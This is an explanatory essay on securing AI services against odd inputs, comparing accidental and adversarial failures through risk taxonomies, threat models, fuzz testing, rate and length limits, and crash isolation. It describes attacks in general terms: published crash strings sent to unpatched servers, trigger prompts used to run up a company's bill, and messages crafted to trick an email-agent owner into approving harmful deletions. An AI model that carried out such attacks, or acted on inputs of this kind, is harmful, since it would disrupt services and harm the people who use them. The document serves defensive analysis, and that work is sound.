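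The opposing view defines security by what people can lose. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, a 2012 handbook from the US standards agency, says that information security risks arise from the loss of confidentiality (private information gets out), integrity (information becomes wrong or disappears) or availability (people can't use a service). It defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could do such harm through an information system. One of its examples is a server that goes offline, which could happen because of an attack, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure.

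Innocent inputs can cause all three losses. A repeated word can make a model reveal memorized text, compaction can lead an agent to delete emails, and a one-pixel image can stop a server. Revealing a stranger's phone number does the stranger the same harm whether the user was malicious or only bored. Other lists of risks also include unintentional causes. The Software Engineering Institute's *Taxonomy of Operational Cyber Security Risks* (2010) lists inadvertent actions and failures to act alongside deliberate ones, and Microsoft's *Appendix C*, part of an older guide to security risk, includes the "uninformed user" among common threats.

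Accidents and attacks can also share a cause. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, fed random characters to standard programs. One of the crashes came from the same programming practice that had given the Internet worm of 1988 one of its ways into computers. Such a program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for a line of text and never checks the line's length. A long line of random characters spills into the neighbouring memory and crashes the program, but an attacker can write a line that makes the computer run the attacker's commands. Developers who dismissed such a crash because only noise had caused it could therefore leave a way in for an attacker.

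A drawback of the broad definition is that it makes floods and power cuts security problems too. But the two views are useful for different decisions. The severity of the harm determines how urgently a fault needs repair, and the harm can be just as great without an attacker. Whether someone is trying to cause the failure determines how to test the repair, because a repair that stops every accident may fail within minutes against a person who can keep trying.

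### How official schemes classify innocent failures

NIST's handbook sorts threats by source. West Virginia University's *Taxonomy of Threat Sources*, which reproduces the handbook's table, describes accidental sources as people who make mistakes in their everyday work. Structural sources are failures of an organization's own equipment or software, and environmental sources include disasters and outages beyond its control. Adversarial sources are people, groups or states that try to exploit a weakness.

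Innocent odd inputs don't fit neatly into this list. The designer who typed "fortawesome" made no mistake, and neither did the marketer who put a one-pixel image in an email. These failures are mainly structural, because the fault is in the vocabulary or the image-processing software. A customer who presses Enter too soon is an accidental source, but the model must also have a fault to respond with an invented document. NIST allows one event to have several sources.

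The handbook's most useful distinction is between estimating the likelihood of accidents and of attacks. It recommends using historical evidence and other data for accidents, whereas the estimate for attacks depends on the adversary's intent, capability and choice of target. NATS had processed 15 million flight plans without trouble, which is good evidence that accidents of that kind were rare, but no evidence about what someone who knew of the flaw could do.

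Adversaries also respond to defences, which NIST calls threat shifting. They may wait, choose another target, spend more or change their method. Someone who pastes 20,000 spaces by accident does not adapt to defences in these ways.

NIST's newer guide to attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), has a narrower scope. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that design flaws can cause failures without an attacker, but they exclude these failures. A company that uses only this guide could therefore prepare for an attacker's message designed to overload its chatbot but overlook a blank form that causes the same overload.

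*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), from Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, lists 11 intentional failures, which involve an attacker, and 6 unintentional ones. It labels each intentional failure by whether it compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability, and labels all the unintentional ones "safety of the system". The unintentional failures include mishandling noisy images and testing under unrealistic conditions.

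This division has no place for accidental crashes. The list includes corrupt input that triggers a bug in supporting software, but only as an attack. It defines unintentional failures as results that are "formally correct but completely unsafe", which doesn't describe a server that stops. Yet availability is defined as assurance that authorized people can access the system, and a crash breaks that assurance whoever causes it. The definition of integrity is harder to apply to accidents because it requires that only authorized parties can modify the system, and an email agent that deletes too much has its owner's permission to make changes.

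The EU's AI Act covers failures of high-risk AI systems both with and without an attacker. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, paragraph 4 requires such systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. A provider therefore can't avoid responsibility for a failure by showing that nobody intended it. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorized third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, outputs or performance.

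Article 15's paragraph on errors and faults mentions backups and fail-safe plans, although a backup with identical software wouldn't have helped NATS. Its paragraph on attacks mentions measures to prevent, detect and respond to manipulated data and deceptive inputs. It is less clear which paragraph covers a paying customer who copies a crash trigger out of curiosity, since the customer is allowed to use the service but not to crash it.

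### Four threat models

A threat model states who or what can cause harm, how, and what must be protected. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that research on defences often leaves the threat model vague or assumes an implausible attacker. They ask researchers to specify the attacker's goal, knowledge and available actions, and whether the attacker or the defender acts first.

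Researchers had worried that an attacker could make tiny changes to a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. This takes effort and expertise, and may not work on a real car. Knocking the sign over is easier and always works, and wind can also do it. A car that copes safely with a missing sign is protected whether a person or the wind knocked it down.

Four models cover most of the failures from odd inputs.

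| Who supplies the input | What they want | What they know about the fault | What they do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| User who errs | An answer | Nothing | Reword the message or give up |
| Third party with odd data | Something unrelated to the AI | Nothing, and perhaps not even that a model will read the data | Carry on as before |
| Curious person | To see the failure | A published trigger | Try it a few times and perhaps share the result |
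| Unskilled attacker | To harm a service or its users | Published triggers and guesswork | Repeat what works and change what doesn't |

The programmer whose post took Stack Overflow offline fits the first model. A single mistake like this can do as much damage as a repeated attack if the software keeps processing the same input.

In the second model, the user may never see the input, such as a one-pixel tracking image in an email that crashes the server behind an AI agent. The agent's owner can't avoid the image by being careful, and the marketer who sent it has no reason to leave it out, because it works as intended in email programs. Only the company that runs the agent or the model can prevent the crash.

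Nicholls's experiment with "see the below" is an example of the third model. Nicholls had read about the prompt and sent it to see what Claude Opus 5 would do. Most of the harm from that prompt falls on the person who sends it, who may receive a disturbing reply. But someone who sent a server-crashing string out of the same curiosity would interrupt other people's work.

The fourth model covers someone who takes the crash strings from Ding and colleagues' slides and sends them to an unpatched server to shut it down. The attacker only needs to be able to copy text. Gilmer and colleagues give a harmless example of how little skill an attacker may need. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that judges whether a photo shows a hot dog, posted pictures that had fooled it. Some showed ordinary objects, such as a granola bar and a traffic cone, and another showed a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

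An unskilled attacker can also send ordinary inputs until one fails, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. If a model fails on a share *p* of ordinary messages, and each attempt is independent, then

average number of attempts = 1/*p*

An attacker who tries inputs at random needs 100 attempts on average to find a failure if the failure rate is 1%, and a million if it is one in a million. Repairs that make innocent failures rarer therefore force this attacker to make more attempts, but they don't stop one who searches more effectively. Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment with artificial data in which an adversary could reliably find errors even though the model failed on fewer than one ordinary input in 100 million.

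Unlike attackers, innocent senders also don't choose their inputs based on how the model works, so a developer can collect past failures, repair them and expect future inputs to be similar. A table of repaired glitch tokens works well for innocent senders, but an attacker who can see which tokens it covers will choose another.

### What publicity changes

The same trigger text can fall under several of these threat models in turn. In July 2026, some users had ordinary reasons to send Claude Opus 5 text containing a divider. They posted the strange replies on X, and curious people then tried the prompts themselves. By then, anyone who wanted to run up a company's bill with long replies could have repeatedly sent three dashes to its chatbot.

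Publicity can greatly increase the number of failures. Suppose one message in 10 million contains a trigger by accident, and a service receives 2.5 billion messages a day. If the trigger always works, it causes 250 failures a day. If two million people then read about the trigger and 1% of them try it five times each, they cause another 100,000 failures, as many as accidents would cause in 400 days. Researchers therefore can't use failures recorded after the publicity to estimate how often accidents happen.

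Until a repair is ready, secrecy may prevent nearly all the harm from an attack that nobody would discover by chance, but an innocent trigger keeps causing failures even if it is kept secret. Suppose a private report leads to a repair in 30 days and a public one leads to a repair in 5. In the example above, 7,500 failures occur after the private report and 101,250 after the public one. Nearly all the additional failures after the public report happen to people who chose to try the trigger.

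Whether to publish a trigger immediately or report it privately first depends on who it harms. If the trigger produces a silly answer, early publication does little harm and warns people who might otherwise trust the answer. Austin's results also gave companies a one-line system prompt they could use at once. If the trigger crashes a shared server or reveals a stranger's data, anyone who tries it out of curiosity harms someone else, so the finder should tell the developer privately first.

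Private reporting needs a deadline because some developers don't respond, as Ding and colleagues found. A researcher can also publish the cause without the exact string, but this gives little protection when the cause makes the string easy to guess. For instance, control tokens appear in the public documentation of many models.

Fuzz testing offers an early precedent for openness. According to *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (Miller, Zhang and Heymann, 2021), Miller's group published the tools, test inputs and results of its first study and took them to all the major Unix vendors. A follow-up, *Fuzz Revisited* (Miller, Koski and colleagues, 1995), found that every system it could compare had become noticeably more reliable, though failures were still common. Publication may have contributed, but the comparison can't separate its effect from that of five years of other changes.

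### Testing with random inputs

That first study grew out of a storm in 1988. One of the researchers was working from home over a telephone line, and the rain was adding stray characters to the typed input. The researcher expected the noise but was surprised that it crashed basic Unix programs. According to *An Empirical Study of the Robustness of MacOS Applications Using Random Testing*, a later paper from the same group, the modem dated from before error correction was common.

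Miller and colleagues then imitated the storm's effects. They wrote a program called fuzz that produced random characters, and a second program that passed them to software designed for keyboard input. They varied the length of the input, up to 100,000 characters, and whether it included characters that a screen can't display. A program failed if it crashed or stopped responding. They tested 88 programs on several versions of Unix, and between 24.5% and 33.3% of the programs failed on each system they tested fully.

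Some of the crashes came from input that a careless user might type. Reviewers were nevertheless hostile to the paper, and it was hard to get published. It received an award in 2022 for work on dependable computing, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison.

The method, now known as fuzz testing, still finds faults. When Miller and colleagues repeated the study about 30 years later, 12% of the programs failed on Linux, 16% on macOS and 19% on FreeBSD. These rates were lower than in the first study but somewhat higher than in the group's studies between 1995 and 2006. Some of the faults had been in the code for years. Newer programming languages may not solve the problem. Of 14 programs rewritten in Rust, 3 stopped responding, although the sample is too small for a firm comparison.

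Purely random input can miss faults because a program may reject it before most of its code runs. In the 1995 study, the group sent random data to programs with windows and menus, and most of it got no further than the code that checks incoming messages. When they sent valid messages with random contents, such as mouse clicks inside a real window, they reached more of the programs' code and found more faults.

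Random messages are a slow way to test how a chatbot handles odd inputs. A keyboard has 95 printable characters, counting the space, so a random three-character message will be three dashes only once in 857,375 attempts on average. Testing a list of plausible oddities is much quicker. Repeating each of the 32 punctuation marks between 1 and 100 times gives 3,200 strings. A developer could put each one in an otherwise normal request, then do the same with blank fields, tiny images, very long lines and text that resembles a control token.

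It is harder to decide what counts as a failure in a model than in a Unix program. A test can easily detect a crash or a reply that reaches the length limit. But if a model replies to three dashes with an invented story, the reply ends normally, so a test that looks only for crashes would pass it. For some inputs, a test can compare the replies to two versions of a message that ought to get the same answer, such as one with an extra space and one without.

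Fuzz testing suits the first two threat models best, because users and third parties don't adapt their inputs to the software. It also removes faults that an attacker could have used. But a test that finds no faults is weak evidence that the software is safe from attack, since an attacker can use feedback from each attempt to get to code that random inputs never reach.

### Limits and loop detectors

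Limits protect a service even from faults that nobody has found. A cap on message length curbs quadratic delays like the one at Stack Overflow enough to protect against one careless post. The site's pattern would have needed about 8 million checks for a run of 4,000 spaces, one twenty-fifth as many as for 20,000.

An attacker can send 25 posts instead. The cap still helps, because the attacker must now send 100,000 spaces in total, five times as many as before, to cause the same amount of work. The site can also limit how much each account sends, although an attacker may open several accounts. Replacing the pattern with a function whose work grows only in proportion to the length of the text removes the attacker's advantage.

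A cap on reply length works similarly. If a service stops every reply at 4,000 tokens, one accidental loop can't use more than that, but an attacker can ask for 1,000 such replies. A daily allowance of 100,000 tokens per user would limit each account to 25 replies of the maximum length. It would also restrict a teacher who needs thousands of quiz questions, so a company may want to offer larger allowances on request.

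A time limit can catch delays before the model produces any tokens, but only if it covers the tokenizer and text filters as well as the model. If a filter runs out of time, the service should reject the message, because accepting it unchecked would let slow inputs bypass the filter.

Loop detectors can stop a bad reply well before it reaches the cap. They help with innocent requests that go wrong, such as one for a list of constellations or a question about a seahorse emoji, if the reply repeats itself closely enough. They do little against a person who wants long replies, because that person can ask for 1,250 different riddles. This is an example of threat shifting, and a cap or an allowance is a better defence against it because it applies whatever the reply contains.

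### Rejecting one request without stopping the service

Some inputs will get past the tests and the limits, so the service also needs to contain the damage. In January 1990, ordinary messages between telephone switches spread a failure through AT&T's network, as Bellovin (2010) describes in a lecture on software failures. One switch took itself out of service to recover from a fault. When it returned, it notified its neighbours, which triggered a bug that crashed them if two call attempts arrived within a hundredth of a second. Their backup processors crashed in the same way. As each switch restarted, it sent its own notification and exposed its neighbours to the same bug.

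The attempt to recover spread the failure. A model server has a similar problem if it retries every request from a batch that crashed. A safer procedure is to set the whole batch aside, restart the server for new requests, and test the old ones on a spare copy. Suppose a batch of 16 contains one request that always causes a crash. The software can run eight of them on the spare copy. If the copy crashes, the faulty request is among those eight; otherwise, it is among the other eight. Repeating the test with four requests, then two, then one identifies the faulty request in four tests, with at most four crashes on the spare copy. The other 15 users still get their replies, and the sender of the faulty request gets an error message.

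The service can then block exact copies of that request. This works well against third-party data, because a program may send the same tiny image every hour, but an attacker can defeat the block by altering one character or pixel. The better repair is to check for the condition that causes the crash, such as a mismatch in the number of image patches, and reject any request that meets it. This catches every image with the same problem, whoever sends it.

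A program that cleans up invisible characters has the same weakness as a filter that blocks exact copies, since an attacker may find a character missing from its list.

### Approval outside the model

An approval step outside the model, like the one suggested for an inbox such as Yue's, protects against all four kinds of sender because it doesn't depend on what the model has read.

An attacker may then try to deceive the owner instead, for example by sending messages that make a harmful deletion look like routine tidying. The company can further limit the damage by keeping deleted emails for 30 days where the agent can't access them. This also helps an owner who approves the wrong list by mistake.

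### When to accept a cost for ordinary users

Caps, filters and warnings can make a service worse for people who send normal messages. Gilmer and colleagues criticize defences that protect a model against unlikely attacks while increasing its errors on ordinary inputs. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, argues that it is usually unrealistic to assume that an attacker is always present or never present.

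A simple calculation shows how common attacks must be before a defence is worthwhile. Suppose it lowers the success rate on ordinary messages by *L* percentage points and raises it on attacks by *G* points. If every message matters equally, the defence helps overall when the share of attacks is greater than

*L* / (*L* + *G*)

A defence that loses 2 points on ordinary messages and gains 26 on attacks is worthwhile only if attacks make up more than about 7% of messages. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of image classifiers in which one defended model was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, and another was never the best choice, whatever the level of attack.

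The reminder to write concisely, which Feiglin and colleagues tested, looks poor by this measure for some models. It reduced the share of full answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash by 38.4 points. Even if it had prevented every excessive reply, it would be justified only if the requests that trigger such replies made up more than 28% of messages. If preventing one excessive reply mattered as much as 1,000 ordinary answers, the threshold would fall to about 0.04%. A daily allowance that hardly any ordinary user reaches would be worthwhile at a much lower rate of attack, because it would barely affect everyone else.
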